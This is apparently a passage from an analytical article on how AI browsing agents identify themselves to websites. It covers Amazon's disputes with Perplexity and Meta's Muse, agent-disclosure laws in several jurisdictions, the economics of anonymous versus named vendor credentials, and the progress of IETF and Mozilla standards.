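Amazon has since turned to contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, showing users a notice that an unauthorised agent violated its conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, yet it evidently recognised Muse well enough to block it. About three weeks later, Meta appears to have started signing some of Muse's requests. Signing addresses the complaint about identification, but it also makes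 Muse easier to block. Amazon had already asked Meta to remove its store from Muse altogether.

The Perplexity case continues. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut parts of the suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

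An anonymous credential would hardly have prevented the dispute. If the credential were limited to agents, it would have shown Amazon that Comet's assistant was an agent, and Amazon could then have refused it. If the assistant had carried its user's credential instead, the credential would not have identified it as an agent, which Amazon wanted to know.

### What the law requires

No law in the EU, China or the United States appears to generally require agents to tell websites which company made them. The closest disclosure laws protect people in conversation. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty probably doesn't cover an agent requesting a page about boots, because the request goes to a server, but it might if the agent began chatting with a sales assistant. California's bot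 law forbids misleading a person about a bot's artificial identity to make a sale or influence a vote.

The US federal BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits getting around technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. An agent that only hid its vendor wouldn't obviously break the law, but someone who collected fifty endorsements to buy fifty people's share of concert tickets might.

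In China, the Cybersecurity Law requires services such as messaging and online publishing to check their users' real identities. An anonymous credential couldn't replace that check. He et al. don't describe any general requirement for agents to use the government's own agent-identity system.

The EU's digital identity rules require an organisation that wants to rely on people's identity wallets to register in its own member state and declare what data it will request. In the Clear Human Web, the issuer would presumably have to register, since only the issuer checks the wallet. A shop that used MoLE to check proofs from wallet documents directly might itself have to register. Many small shops would rather leave that to a large moderator, which would further encourage centralisation.

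### Which vendors gain from a name

Cloudflare observes that some large operators identify themselves because reliable access is worth it, while others hide because they expect to be blocked, want anonymity or act for users. Naming the vendor can help an established company's agents get admitted, but it does little for a new company that shops don't recognize.

Suppose 70% of shops would admit agents from a vendor named Alder, 60% would admit Birch's, 40% Cedar's, 20% Dogwood's and 10% Elm's. The five vendors agree to use a shared list that conceals which of them made an agent, and the share of shops that accept the list is their average, 40%. Alder and Birch did better under their own names, so they leave. The average for the remaining three is 23%, so Cedar leaves too. The average then falls to 15% and Dogwood leaves, so Elm is alone on the list, which no longer conceals its name. Economists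 describe the same kind of unravelling in markets such as used cars, where buyers who can't judge quality pay an average price and the best sellers leave.

Real vendors might stay for other reasons. A shop that knows a vendor's name can exclude it as easily as admit it, and a vendor may value protection from pages designed for its model. But Alder gains little of that protection, because with 60% of the traffic it is the shop's best guess anyway. If Alder left, the other four would be harder to identify, because Birch would have half of their combined traffic and the shop's best guess would be right 50% of the time instead of 60%. However, a list without Alder would cover only 40% of agent visits, so the shop would have less reason to support it.

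Alder could also do both, signing its name where that helps and using the anonymous credential where it doesn't. But if vendors hid their names only when they expected a refusal, shops would start to treat anonymity as a bad sign. Anonymous admission therefore works best if the shop offers it to everyone on the same terms as named admission, or if the large vendors commit to using it before they know which sites will block them.

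### Where the standards stand

The IETF's work on named agents is further along than its work on anonymous ones. Its Web Bot Auth group adopted the signed-request draft in September 2026, after a slow start. In November 2025, Eric Rescorla and others had objected to the group's documents and asked it to define the problem and its use cases first (IETF, 2025 minutes). By July 2026, Rescorla had his own proposal, Anonymous Bot Authentication. The IETF scheduled 40 minutes for it on 22 July, the same as for the signed-request draft (IETF, 2026 agenda).

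Anonymous Bot Authentication was still an individual draft in its July version, so the group had not adopted it, despite giving it equal time on the agenda. The group's charter may also be an obstacle, because it describes clients that authenticate as belonging to a particular company or product, and anonymous credentials are designed to avoid that.

MoLE is at an earlier stage. The IETF has a mailing list for it, but the list doesn't commit the organisation to anything. The July architecture draft is version 00 and expires on 7 January 2027 unless renewed or replaced. Mozilla said in June 2026 that it would bring drafts, when ready, to the IETF and the W3C.

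The W3C scheduled its annual meeting for 26 to 30 October in Dublin, according to a W3C agenda (2026), and the IETF was due to meet in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, according to NSRC's *Summary Workshop Information*.

Privacy Pass took six years to get from its 2018 paper to published standards, and MoLE requires more from a larger number of parties. Companies don't have to wait for a standard, as Web Bot Auth shows. OpenAI, Google and AWS could each start signing requests without the others, but a vendor that wants to hide its identity needs other vendors to join it and sites that will accept them all.
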